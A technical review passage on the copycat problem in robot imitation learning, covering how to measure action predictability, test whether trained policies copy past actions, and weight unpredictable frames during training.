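The formula for APE does not fix the number of past actions. Wen and colleagues (2020) used nine, while *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used one. With one past action, the model can learn to repeat it or make an average adjustment, but it cannot infer how fast the action is changing. If a driver turns the wheel steadily, but at different rates on different occasions, the prediction error is somewhat high throughout the turn. With two past actions, the model can extrapolate the movement, so the error is high only at the beginning and end of the turn.

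Gains shrink as the window of past actions grows. Yang and colleagues built a planner that proposes actions from past actions and camera images, then hid part of the action history without retraining the planner. When the planner executed 25 steps before replanning, its success rate was 2.35% with no past actions, 60.18% with one, 76.92% with five and 81.35% with 32. When it replanned every ten steps, it did best with a single past action. These are success rates for one planner, not prediction errors, but they suggest that most of the useful information is in the latest few actions.

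It makes sense to set the window in seconds instead of steps. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) gives its robot policies about one second of past actions, or 20 steps on a physical robot that receives 20 commands a second. Nine actions would cover just under half a second on that robot, and less than a fifth of a second at 50 commands a second.

#### Absolute and relative actions

How predictable a movement looks can depend on how the dataset records it. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) defines an absolute action as a target pose in coordinates fixed to the robot's base, and a delta action as a step measured from the pose the robot has reached.

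An arm that moves 1 cm per step and stops at 20 cm has absolute targets ending in 18, 19, 20, 20, 20 and corresponding deltas of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Repeating the last absolute target gives a 1 cm error on every moving frame but none once the arm stops. Repeating the last delta is wrong only on the first stopped frame. A model that sees two past absolute targets can make the same predictions as repeating the last delta, by adding the difference between the two targets to the latest one. On the first stopped frame it then predicts 21 cm, which is wrong by 1 cm. If the arm lags behind its commands, the absolute and delta versions agree only approximately.

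Absolute actions also reveal where the arm is. A model that receives "20 cm, above the bin" may predict that the gripper will open because it always opens there. The resulting low APE reflects the arm's position as well as the smoothness of its motion. The simplest rule is to compute APE on the same kind of action the policy will output. *Acting While Understanding* follows this rule for the action histories it gives its policies.

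#### Sampling rate

Recording at a higher rate makes smooth behaviour look more predictable. If the arm's controller records twice as often, each step is half as long, and the squared error of copying a steady movement falls to a quarter. At the traffic light, doubling the rate gives 200 brake frames and 200 throttle frames. The switch still scores about 0.99, but the mean score over all frames halves to 0.0025, although the car did the same thing.

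*FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates how this affects training. In one experiment, a small network learned to predict a smooth curve through four random points, one value at a time, with each value rounded into one of 256 bins. The curves stayed the same while the number of time steps varied from 25 to 800. The error rose steeply with the number of steps, until the network just copied the first value. When the curves were compressed into frequency components before training, the error stayed low however many steps there were. Without compression, more steps meant that each new value added less to the previous one, until the network had almost nothing to learn from.

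Average APE is comparable between two datasets only after resampling them to the same frame rate. A percentage cut-off also depends on frame rate, because the top 10% of a faster recording contains more frames for the same number of decisions.

#### Scaling the action dimensions

The squared errors add up across the dimensions of an action, so the dimension with the largest numbers dominates. If a dataset records joint angles in radians and gripper opening on a scale from 0 to 100, APE will mostly reflect errors in the gripper opening. Rescaling fixes this. Yang and colleagues subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Pertsch and colleagues map the 1st and 99th percentiles of each dimension to −1 and 1, so that a few extreme values do not compress the rest into a narrow range.

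The gripper can dominate the APE even after rescaling. On a scale from −1 to 1, an unexpected closing adds 4 to the squared error, while an arm movement that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01. Yang and colleagues analysed gripper transitions separately for their shuffling test, and reporting one APE per dimension also separates the gripper from the arm.

Scaling also affects comparisons between absolute and delta actions. Suppose the arm's absolute targets have a standard deviation of 10 cm and its deltas have one of 0.5 cm. After dividing each by its standard deviation, the same 1 cm prediction error at the stop gives a squared error of 0.01 for absolute actions and 4 for deltas.

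The raw mean APE is also hard to compare across tasks. Wen and colleagues (2020) reported errors on expert trajectories for several simulated robots, ranging from 0.0000146 for Reacher, a two-joint arm, to 0.693 for Humanoid. The experts may use very different ranges of action, so we can't rank the tasks by predictability from these errors. Dividing the mean APE by the variance of the expert's actions allows a fairer comparison. In the traffic light example, this gives 0.005/0.25, so past actions leave about 2% of the variance unexplained.

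#### Action chunks

Many current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. For them, one-step APE underestimates how often copying fails. If the policy at the traffic light outputs 20 actions at once, the switch falls inside every chunk that starts between frames 82 and 101. A policy that fills each chunk by repeating the last action gets 210 of the 3,600 actions in the 180 complete chunks wrong, or 5.8%, compared with 0.5% for one-step prediction. Wen and colleagues argue that cloning favours a policy that copies when copying rarely fails. If they are right, predicting chunks should reduce that advantage. An action-only model for such a policy should predict the whole chunk.

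Chunks can also create false changepoints. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes step-wise deltas, measured from the preceding step, from chunk-wise deltas, measured from the robot's state at the start of the chunk. If an arm moves 1 cm per step and each chunk has four steps, the chunk-wise deltas over two chunks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4. If someone joins these chunks end to end and computes APE, a model with a short window can mispredict the action at every boundary, although the arm never changes speed. It is better to compute APE on the original sequence.

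### What a low score shows

A low APE on a frame shows that a shortcut is available there, but not that any policy uses it. Researchers who study text have the same problem with partial-input baselines, models that receive only part of the information needed for a task. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) examines datasets in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, a model given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time. A model given both sentences was right 91% of the time, and it might have relied on the same cues in the second sentence.

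To find out whether the full model relied on the shortcut, they edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed, and left the second sentence the same. For five of the six possible changes of answer, the full model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples. For the sixth, it was right on 42%. So the model mostly did not depend on the shortcut, although it was present in the data. Robot policies also differ in how much they rely on such shortcuts. When Torne and colleagues applied an action-only model to the policies' own runs, older regression policies were more predictable than the experts, while diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, were less predictable than the experts.

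A low score does not necessarily mean the data is faulty, either. Yang and colleagues removed the images from the part of their planner that proposes actions, leaving only the action history. Average success fell by 8.86 percentage points, but success rose on three of the five tasks. The planner still used images to evaluate the proposals, so past actions alone did not determine its choice.

A frame can have low APE even when the scene mattered. While the car waits at the red light, the driver keeps braking because the light is red. If the light had turned green at frame 50, the driver would have pulled away then. The 99 waiting frames have low APE because the right action was the same as the previous one. APE finds the moments when an observation changed the expert's behaviour but misses those when an observation kept it the same.

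A dataset with a high average APE can still contain shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with two text datasets that contain trivial patterns visible only in the full input. Partial-input models fail on both, but a full-input model can reach perfect accuracy by using the pattern. In robot data, the camera view may reveal the task in every frame, and a model that receives no images cannot detect this shortcut.

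### What a high score can mean

A high APE score may mean that the expert responded to something in the scene, which is the case Wen and colleagues want to find, or that the recorded action is wrong. They acknowledge that noisy labels would also score high, but say they had not run into this problem in their experiments.

In their driving data, 10% of the expert's actions were deliberately disturbed so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes. APE will flag the disturbance if a dataset stores the disturbed action as the label, but if it stores the action the expert intended, APE will flag the correction that follows, which is a genuine response.

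A single faulty label often causes two consecutive prediction errors. In the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, a model trained to predict that actions repeat is wrong when the 1 appears and again when the 0 returns. A lasting switch causes only one error. A driver briefly tapping the brake also causes two, so the pattern is a reason to inspect the frame rather than delete it.

The expert may also have had a free choice. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 0, which steers straight into the obstacle, and APE is 1 whichever side the driver chose. More information about the scene would not reduce this error, because both sides are open. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes the same failure in robot policies trained by regression, which merge several valid actions into one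 compromise.

Finally, the expert may have reacted to something the recording didn't capture, such as a sound or an object outside the camera's view. From the data alone, that reaction looks like noise.

### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test is to train a second model, φ, on the same past actions plus the current observation, and see how much the error falls on each held-out frame:

Gₜ = APEₜ − (φ*(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …, oₜ) − aₜ)².

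A large gain Gₜ means that the observation contained information about the expert's action that past actions did not. Both models need the past actions as input because images can reveal past actions too. The second model then gains nothing from information that both already have. *Conditional probing* (2021), which uses this design to study language models, gives the first model a constant, such as zeros, in place of the extra input.

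Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, express the same comparison in bits. For an input X, a target Y and a suspected shortcut Φ, they estimate

I(X → Y | Φ) = H(Y | Φ) − H(Y | Φ, X),

where H is the average of −log₂ of the probability that a trained model gives to the correct answer on held-out data. If the result exceeds a small tolerance ε, the shortcut is insufficient, meaning that the rest of the input adds something. They usually set ε to 0.01. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full text carried 0.649 bits about the label and a list of offensive words carried 0.563. The dataset passed at a tolerance of 0.01 but would have failed at 0.1.

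The traffic light gives a similar result. After a brake frame, the action-only model assigns a probability of 0.01 to throttle. If a second model reads the light perfectly, the observation provides −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits at the switch, about 0.014 bits on each of the other 99 frames that follow a brake, and nothing after that. The average is 0.041 bits, which also passes a threshold of 0.01 and fails one of 0.1. Averaging over the whole dataset can make the traffic light look almost irrelevant, so the models have to be compared frame by frame, or at least separately on the frames with high APE.

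*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) provides evidence that scores for single examples can also expose bad labels. The score compares the probability that a model gives to the correct label with and without the input, and it is negative when the probability is higher without the input. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, some of the lowest-scoring sentences had the wrong label.

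To separate noise from free choice, a model must be able to represent several answers. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) train a generative policy, which can produce different actions for the same observation, and draw many samples from it on every frame. They then estimate the samples' entropy, a measure of how widely the samples spread. They expect entropy to be high where the operator has several reasonable options, such as when moving an arm through free air, and low where the task demands precision, such as when picking something up.

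They used these estimates to speed up demonstrations, skipping more frames where entropy was high. In simulation, this raised one type of policy's average success rate from 77% to 82% and made the policy 2.1 times as fast. Skipping every other action at run time, regardless of entropy, lowered success to 69%. The exact action does seem to matter less where entropy is high.

The same samples could help sort frames with high APE. The recorded action should lie close to one of several clusters of samples if the expert chose freely, and far from all of them if the label is wrong. The following table combines these checks. Their use on high-APE frames is a proposal based on the methods above.

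| Reason for high APE | Effect of adding the observation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Response to something visible | Error falls | Mask the suspected cue and recompute the gain |
| Wrong label | Error stays high | Look for a second peak, or an action far from all samples |
| Free choice | Error stays high | Look for several clusters of samples, with the action in one of them |
| Response to something unrecorded | Error stays high | Ask the expert, or add the missing sensor |

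Finding no gain is weaker evidence than finding a clear one, because changepoint frames are rare and the second model may have had too few examples to learn what a green light looks like. A model that starts from pretrained image features is more likely to learn this, and the test is worth repeating with a larger model before treating the frame as noise.

A clear gain can also mislead, because the observation may contain its own shortcut. In the car with the dashboard brake light, an image that includes the dashboard would sharply reduce the error on the frame where braking begins, although the light is a result of the braking. Images captured slightly after the recorded commands would have the same effect, since they would show the car already slowing. Recomputing the gain with the dashboard masked, or with the image from a few frames earlier, would show how much of it came from the view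 of the road.

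## How can one tell whether a trained policy copies its past actions?

A low APE cannot show whether a particular policy relies on past actions. To find that out, engineers can record the policy's own runs and measure how predictable its actions are, search the network's internal features for the previous action, or alter the input and see whether the output changes. Recording runs requires a simulator or robot, while the other two checks need only recorded frames and access to the network.

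### The rollout test

In their 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues reasoned that a policy that copies its past actions should produce sequences that are easier to predict than the expert's. They let the cloned policy act and recorded these runs, called rollouts. They then trained a fresh action-only model on the rollouts, a two-layer network that predicts each action from the nine before it, and measured its squared error on rollouts that they had held out. They did the same with the expert's trajectories. The action predictability ratio compares the two errors:

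R = (action-only error on expert trajectories) / (action-only error on the policy's rollouts).

If R is above 1, the policy is more predictable than the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the action-only model's squared error was 8.60 × 10⁻³ on the expert and 1.07 × 10⁻³ on the history policy, so R was about 8. Taking the square root, its typical error was about 2.8 times as large on the expert as on the policy. Wen and colleagues report the logarithm of R, which is 0 when the policy and expert are equally predictable. Torne and colleagues, like this section, use R itself.

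A separate action-only model should be fitted to the policy's own actions. If a robot drags one leg in a steady rhythm and the expert never moved like that, a model fitted to the expert would make large errors on the robot's actions even though they repeat. The two models should take the same number of past actions as input and use the same frame rate and amount of training data, since each of these changes the error.

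### Predictability and reward on six simulated robots

Wen and colleagues ran the test on six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They hid the velocities, so the policies received only joint positions. They gave the history policy the last two observations. The rewards are averages over five training runs.

| Task | R for the history policy | Single-frame reward | History reward | Expert reward |
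|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 1,780 |
| Ant | about 10 | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 587 | 565 | 4,963 |

The history policy was more predictable than the expert on every task. Wen and colleagues plotted its predictability against its reward as a fraction of the expert's and found an inverse correlation. The history policy earned 61% of the expert's reward on HalfCheetah, where R was lowest, and 11% on Humanoid, where R was highest. Ant doesn't fit the trend, since the policy earned 75% of the expert's reward there despite the second-highest R. Because the plot has only one point per robot, it can't separate the effect of copying from the difficulty of the task, and a humanoid is harder to control than a two-legged cheetah for many reasons.

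Some failures looked like copying. A Walker2d policy held its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

Even so, the history policy scored higher than the single-frame policy on five of the six tasks, though the margin on Hopper was well within the variation between runs. So a high ratio doesn't mean the policy would do better without its history.

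Comparing two policies on the same robot gives better evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained policies to discard information about the previous action, and these had a lower R and a higher average reward on all six tasks. On Hopper, R fell from 8.0 to 3.8 and the reward rose from 293 to 1,086. But a policy can be no more predictable than the expert and still perform much worse. On Walker2d, the policy's R fell to 0.8, below the expert's level, yet its reward was only 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428.

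### Searching the features for the previous action

A probe is a small model trained to recover some quantity from a policy's internal features, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute. Wen and colleagues trained one on Hopper to recover the previous action. They gave the probe the current action as well as the features, because consecutive actions are similar and the current action already reveals much about the previous one.

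A probe predicting the previous action from the current action alone had a squared error of 5.00 × 10⁻³. Adding the history policy's features reduced the error to 0.38 × 10⁻³, so the features contained much more information about the previous action than the current action did. With features from a policy trained to discard that information, the error was 5.97 × 10⁻³, no better than without features.

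A probe can find information that the policy doesn't use. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, instructed four robot policies to pick up a different object in a familiar scene. Linear probes recovered the newly named object accurately, but in simulation the policies reached for it in at most 13% of trials and usually reached for the original object instead. Finding the previous action in a policy's features likewise shows only that the policy could copy it.

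A probe's result also depends on whether the frames come from demonstrations or from the policy's own rollouts. *BPP* describes a simulated robot that enters a seven-digit password, so it must track how many buttons it has pressed. A probe could predict this count from the policy's features on held-out demonstrations. On the policy's own rollouts, the probe's error was 7.2 times as high for a policy that had learned to predict ten actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high for one that had learned to predict 50.

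The researchers then trained the image encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, to predict the count directly. Accuracy improved on held-out demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on rollouts, and the success rate dropped from 55.5% to 19.0%. This experiment concerns task progress rather than the previous action, but it is a reason to run any probe on rollouts as well as demonstrations.

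### Changing the input

Anyone with the network can edit a trained policy's input and run it again, which makes the policy easier to experiment on than a recorded expert, who can no longer be shown a different scene.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, did this with driving policies in CARLA. Each history policy received the current camera image and the six before it, but not the car's speed. From the validation data, they took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving. They replaced all six earlier images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still, and counted how often the policy now chose to stop:

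(moving, drives with the real history, stops with the frozen history) / (moving, drives with the real history).

The current image was the same in both cases. If the road is clear but the car appears to have been stopped, a policy that decides by what is on the road should drive, whereas one that continues its apparent past behaviour should stay stopped.

| Policy | Decisions that changed to a stop | Probe error for the previous action | Episodes completed in dense traffic |
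|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history policy | 40.88% | 0.0483 | 34.1 |
| History policy with extra weight on changepoint frames | 22.96% | 0.0504 | 41.9 |
| Chuang and colleagues' policy | 16.18% | 0.0750 | 52.0 |

Chuang and colleagues interpret each change to a stop as the policy repeating its last apparent action. Under this interpretation, their own policy, designed to keep the previous action out of its memory of earlier frames, repeated that action in 16.18% of decisions, while the plain history policy did so in nearly half. The ranking of the three policies matches how well they drove in the training town.

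Extra weight on changepoint frames cut the share of changed decisions by almost half but barely changed how well the probe could recover the previous action. The policy apparently still encoded that action but relied on it less, so the probe alone would not have revealed most of the difference between the first two rows.

The percentages are not exact rates of copying, because freezing the earlier images also makes other traffic appear stationary, and a car that seems to have stopped ahead is a good reason to brake. Chuang and colleagues report that the plain history policy also stopped when no vehicle or pedestrian was ahead and the light was not red, which is harder to explain as sensible braking. They don't give a separate percentage for these scenes, so some of the 16.18% may be sensible stops.

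The test also covers only one kind of copying, where a car that seems to be stopped stays stopped. It would miss a policy that keeps driving when a pedestrian steps out. To check for that, one could edit a pedestrian into a moving car's current image and leave its history unchanged. Similarly, after a series of frames at a red light, one could change only the newest frame to green. A policy that copies will output 0 for both versions, while one that responds to the light will switch from 0 to 1.

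### Do current policies still copy?

The rollout measurements in MuJoCo and the input changes in CARLA both used regression policies, which output a single action for each input. Many robot policies now use diffusion, which starts from random noise and so can produce different actions for the same input.

Torne and colleagues applied the rollout test to regression and diffusion policies on three manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark. R was above 1 for the regression policies and well below 1 for the diffusion policies, whose actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's by this measure. They concluded that diffusion policies have the opposite problem to copying, because they make too little use of past actions even when given a long history. The paper's main text describes an action-only model that uses one past action, but an appendix describes one that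 uses 15. Wen and colleagues used nine, so the ratios from the two studies are not directly comparable.

#### Past-token prediction

Their remedy, past-token prediction, makes the policy predict the actions it has already taken along with those it is about to take. From the observations of the last k steps, the policy outputs

âₜ₋ₖ, …, âₜ, …, âₜ₊ₕ,

and the training loss covers the whole sequence. To predict the earlier actions well, the network has to retain information about them. This is the reverse of what Wen and colleagues did in 2020, when they trained a policy to discard that information.

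Training on long image histories takes a lot of memory, so Torne and colleagues divided the training into stages. They first trained the image encoder with a short history, then froze it and stored its output for every frame. They then trained the rest of the policy on the stored features of the long history. On the three RoboMimic tasks, this performed as well as ordinary training and took a fifth of the time.

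At run time, the policy can also use past-token prediction to choose among samples. It generates several candidate sequences, compares the past part of each with the actions the robot took, and executes the best match. Using five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

The next table gives success rates in percent for the three RoboMimic tasks and the average over all six simulated tasks in the paper. The short-history policies received two frames and the long-history policies received 16.

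| Policy | Square | Tool hang | Transport | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, short history | 19 | 14 | 48 | 31.3 |
| Regression, long history | 78 | 40 | 51 | 64.8 |
| Regression, long history, past-token prediction | 74 | 41 | 63 | 67.8 |
| Diffusion, short history | 79 | 51 | 60 | 49.5 |
| Diffusion, long history | 17 | 0 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Diffusion, long history, past-token prediction | 89 | 75 | 67 | 80.7 |

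Past-token prediction greatly improved the success of diffusion policies with a long history and brought their predictability close to the expert's. Simply adding the last 16 actions to the input did not produce a similar improvement, so the policies had not been failing for lack of access to those actions. On four physical-robot tasks that required memory, success averaged 70% with past-token prediction and 15% for policies with a short history. Policies with a long history but no past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

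The regression results suggest that a ratio above 1 does not always indicate harmful copying. The long-history regression policies were more predictable than the expert, yet they outperformed the short-history ones on all three tasks where Torne and colleagues measured the ratio. If they were copying, the harm was smaller than the benefit of the extra frames.

#### When does predicting past actions help?

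BPP tested past-token prediction on four physical tasks with a two-armed robot. Adding it to a history policy's training raised success from 5% to 40% on swapping mugs and from 21% to 52% on a stacking puzzle. The gain was smaller on scooping two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl, from 25% to 35%, and success stayed at 0% on searching drawers for a key.

According to BPP, predicting past actions helps only if those actions reveal how far the task has progressed. In the stacking puzzle, past actions show which pieces the robot has already moved. In the drawer search, the arm pulls back the same way whether the drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the key, so a policy can reconstruct the motion perfectly without distinguishing the two cases.

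#### Larger datasets and other architectures

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) question whether long histories are as harmful as the earlier papers suggest. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks, varying the history length, the architecture and the number of demonstrations (half the typical number for each task, the typical number, and twice that number).

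On Lift, a simple grasping task, policies with long histories did as well as those with short ones even on the smallest dataset. On Square and on Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, long histories lowered performance when data was scarce, but the drop shrank as the dataset grew. With twice the usual data, the remaining drop on Square was not statistically significant.

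The results also depended on the network's architecture. Agarwal and colleagues' best design combined a UNet, a convolutional network that removes the noise from the actions, with cross-attention, which lets the network draw on each past frame separately. A more common design, which merges all the frames into one long vector, did worse with long histories when there was little data. The third design, a transformer, largely failed even after they enlarged it. Torne and colleagues used a version of this transformer, so the collapse of their long-history diffusion policies may be due more to that network than to diffusion policies in general.

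Two further tasks required memory. In one, a robot pushed a block to the centre of a table and then back to whichever side it had come from. In the other, it grasped a brick and moved it in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues looked at the runs in which the robot completed both movements and counted how often it chose the correct side. Long-history policies usually chose correctly, even with little data. They failed mostly because they couldn't push the block properly.

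The familiar gap between open-loop error and closed-loop performance also appeared. With half the usual data on Square and the more common design, longer histories lowered both the validation loss and the success rate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting followed by covariate shift, but copying could also explain the result, which comes from one training run per setting. They measured success but not predictability, and they write that whether causal confusion occurs in diffusion policies still needs rigorous study.

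They also tried to separate the effects of the components of past-token prediction. They point out that the original diffusion policy already predicted past actions, as did their own policies, some of which still failed with long histories. Removing this objective made little difference on the smaller datasets, although with the usual amount of data, predicting past actions had helped on Square and on the block-pushing task with memory. Freezing the image encoder contributed to the gains, alone or combined with past-token prediction, except on the block-pushing task with memory. Choosing among several candidates raised the number of successes in 200 trials only from 175 to 176 on Square and from 188 to 190 on Push-T.

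Freezing the encoder cannot account for the whole gain in Torne and colleagues' experiments, because they also froze it in the policies without past-token prediction. Those policies averaged 16.5%, compared with 80.7% for policies with past-token prediction. The two results are compatible if past-token prediction and a frozen encoder work best together. However, BPP reports that freezing an encoder trained on short histories made long-history policies substantially worse. Both studies used diffusion policies, but on different tasks, so the effect of freezing probably depends on the task and the rest of the training setup.

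#### Signs of copying in 2026

BPP reports behaviour that resembles copying. Its plain history policy was a diffusion policy that predicted 50 actions at a time. On the marshmallow task, it sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after a successful grasp, as if replaying a demonstration. It succeeded in 25% of trials, compared with 40% for a policy that received only the current observation. Agarwal and colleagues later trained plain long-history policies on their own version of this task and reached high success rates with 100 demonstrations. They used a different robot and suggest that the task is forgiving because even an inaccurate grasp in a full bowl catches something.

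Long action chunks seem to be part of why recent policies fail less badly. In BPP's simulated password task, shortening the predicted chunk from 50 actions to ten greatly reduced the history policy's success, but had little effect on a policy given the number of buttons it had pressed. Training with chunks of 50 and executing only ten actions before predicting again still worked much better than training with chunks of ten. This fits the traffic light calculation, where copying fails more often on a chunk than on a single step. BPP also found that a plain history policy caught up on the mug task once it had enough demonstrations, in line with Agarwal and colleagues' results.

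Current policies can still copy their past actions, but a long history no longer makes failure likely if the data and architecture are suitable. Researchers continue to treat the risk as real. *Workspace Models* (2026), a paper on robot memory, lists both copycat behaviour and causal confusion as dangers of long histories.

### What else changes the ratio?

The action predictability ratio measures a property of the policy's output. Wen and colleagues took a high ratio as a sign of copying, and Torne and colleagues took a low one as a sign that the policy neglects its past actions. However, several other factors can raise or lower the ratio, regardless of what the policy attends to.

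**Noise in the demonstrations** raises R. Suppose the expert's action is a smooth response to the scene plus a random tremor with variance 0.007, and that the smooth part alone has an action-only error of 0.001. The expert's error is then at least 0.008. A regression policy that learns the smooth response and averages out the tremor has an error of 0.001, so R is at least 8, as on Hopper, even though the policy has copied nothing. Wen and colleagues trained their experts with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method whose policies normally draw actions at random around a mean. If the recordings contain those draws, part of the high ratios comes from noise that the clones don't reproduce.

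R also rises when the policy makes smaller movements than the expert. If every movement is half as large, the squared error is a quarter as large, so R = 4 even if the timing is identical. Dividing each error by the variance of the same actions removes this effect. The correction fails for a robot that never moves, because its error and variance are both zero.

**A smooth controller** has the same effect. Take a policy that receives only the current image, and suppose the robot averages its output uₜ with the previous command:

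aₜ = 0.5 aₜ₋₁ + 0.5 uₜ.

If uₜ is random with mean zero and variance s², the action-only error without the controller is s². With the controller, the model can predict the half that comes from the previous command, and the error falls to 0.25 s². R quadruples, although the network never had access to a past frame.

Some real systems make a policy depend on its past actions by design. *SAIL* (2025), a method for executing learned tasks faster than the demonstrations, conditions a diffusion policy on its earlier actions to keep successive predictions consistent. The resulting motion was smoother, and the success rate on a lifting task was 97%, compared with 92% for the standard diffusion policy.

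Random sampling lowers the ratio R. If the expert's action-only error is 0.001 and the policy matches the expert apart from independent noise with variance 0.009, the policy's error is at least 0.010 and R is at most 0.1. That is within the range Torne and colleagues found for diffusion policies.

The noise can also consist of large, occasional switches. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1) and stays on that side, while a diffusion policy chooses a side at random at the start of every eight-action chunk. Within a chunk, the next action is fully predictable. At each boundary, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1, so the policy's average error is 1/8, while the expert's is almost zero. R is close to zero because the policy often switches sides between chunks.

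This can happen because the policy ignores its history, as Torne and colleagues suppose, or because it has too little history to use. Agarwal and colleagues observed the second case on the brick-moving task, where a policy with only four observations kept switching between moving to the centre and returning to its neutral position. The jittery motion led to collisions and failed grasps.

Failure also changes the ratio R. Torne and colleagues' long-history diffusion policies succeeded in 17%, 0% and 0% of runs on the three tasks where they measured R, so most of those rollouts show a robot in situations that the demonstrations don't contain. The robot's erratic actions might have caused the failures or resulted from them. A robot stuck against an obstacle would change R in the opposite direction, because it repeats the same command until time runs out.

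#### Separating copying from the alternatives

One useful control is to compute R for a single-frame policy with the same architecture, controller and sampling method, trained on the same demonstrations. Smoothing, sampling and noise in the demonstrations affect both policies, so a large gap between their ratios suggests that the history is the cause. The comparison only works if the single observation doesn't reveal the previous action. If actions are target joint angles, the robot's current joint angles nearly reveal the last target, so the single-frame policy can copy it too.

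One can measure how much randomness a diffusion policy adds by drawing many actions from it for the same input. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) draws 100 actions at each of 507 states and divides their spread by the spread of the demonstrator's actions at the same state. A value above 1 means the policy varies more than the demonstrator, which would lower R without any change in how the policy uses history. The comparison requires a demonstrator that can act many times from the same state, so with a fixed set of human recordings, one can measure only the policy's spread.

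Changing the input addresses the cause more directly than any of these corrections, but a diffusion policy's outputs can also differ because of random noise. Using the same starting noise for both inputs rules this out, and repeating the comparison with many noise samples shows whether the effect is consistent. The most informative frames to edit are those with high APE, such as the moment the traffic light turns green, because on most other frames a policy that copies its past actions and one that responds to the scene produce the same action.

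## Does giving more weight to unpredictable frames produce better policies?

A policy that fails only when the traffic light changes has a low average error, because the light rarely changes. In 2021, Wen and colleagues proposed changing the average. They multiply the loss on each frame by a weight that depends on its APE, the action-only model's error on that frame, and then train the history policy as usual:

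minimise Σ wₜ · (π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ) − aₜ)², where wₜ = f(APEₜ).

Here k is the number of earlier observations, and f is any function that never decreases as APE rises. The policy's inputs, architecture and behaviour at run time stay the same.

### Why weighting should discourage copying

Let ε be the share of changepoint frames, and suppose that a copying policy has a squared error of 1 on each of them and 0 everywhere else. Its mean error is then ε. Let m be the training error of the policy that would earn the most reward. According to Wen and colleagues, behavioural cloning prefers the copying policy whenever

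m > ε.

Smoother expert behaviour makes this more likely by lowering ε. Noisy demonstrations and complex images also make it more likely, by raising m. With the dataset and architecture fixed, there is little to be done about m, but weighting can increase the influence of the changepoints. If each of them has weight W, the copying policy's weighted error is

Wε / (1 − ε + Wε).

If the better policy makes the same error on every frame, its weighted error is still m.

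In the 200-frame recording at the traffic light, copying fails only at the switch, so ε = 1/200 = 0.005. The policy that reads the light has a squared error of 0.01 on every frame.

| Weight on the switch | Copying policy | Policy that reads the light | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | Copying |
| 2 | 0.00995 | 0.01 | Almost equal |
| 5 | 0.0245 | 0.01 | Reading the light |
| 10 | 0.0478 | 0.01 | Reading the light |

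The break-even weight is about 2.01. It rises slightly, to 2.25, if the cut-off is too broad and the weight goes to the top 10% of frames, which include 19 frames of waiting at the red light. With that cut-off, a weight of 5 gives the copying policy an error of 0.018 instead of 0.0245.

Weighting helps only if the better policy has a lower error on the changepoints than the copying policy. A policy that reacts to the green light one frame late has an error of about 1 at the switch, as the copying policy does, so no weight would make its loss lower than the copying policy's. Weighting also has no effect if copying is slightly wrong by the same amount on every frame, because all the weights are then equal.

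Wen and colleagues call the argument "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". It also assumes that training can easily find the copying policy and that there is enough data to avoid overfitting.

One result from Wen and colleagues doesn't fit the inequality. In a driving experiment without the car's speed as an input, the weighted policy ended with a lower unweighted training loss than the ordinary history policy, 0.0167 against 0.0217, even though only the ordinary policy was trained to minimise that loss. Ordinary training therefore failed to find a better policy that also had a lower loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that weighting may keep the optimiser from settling on a shortcut, which is a separate benefit from changing which policy has the lowest loss.

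### Step and softmax weights

Wen and colleagues tried two forms of f. The step rule gives weight W to the frames with the highest APE and weight 1 to the rest. For driving, they used W = 5 on the top 10% of frames, which then have 36% of the total weight.

The softmax rule sets the weights within each training batch:

wᵢ = exp(c · APEᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c · APEⱼ),

where c controls the steepness and is tuned through a temperature setting. At the traffic light, the switch has an APE of 0.98, so c = 1.64 makes it count five times as much as a waiting frame. A frame with an APE of 0.5 would count 2.3 times as much. The waiting frames all keep practically the same weight, which avoids the arbitrary choice of 19 of them under the step rule.

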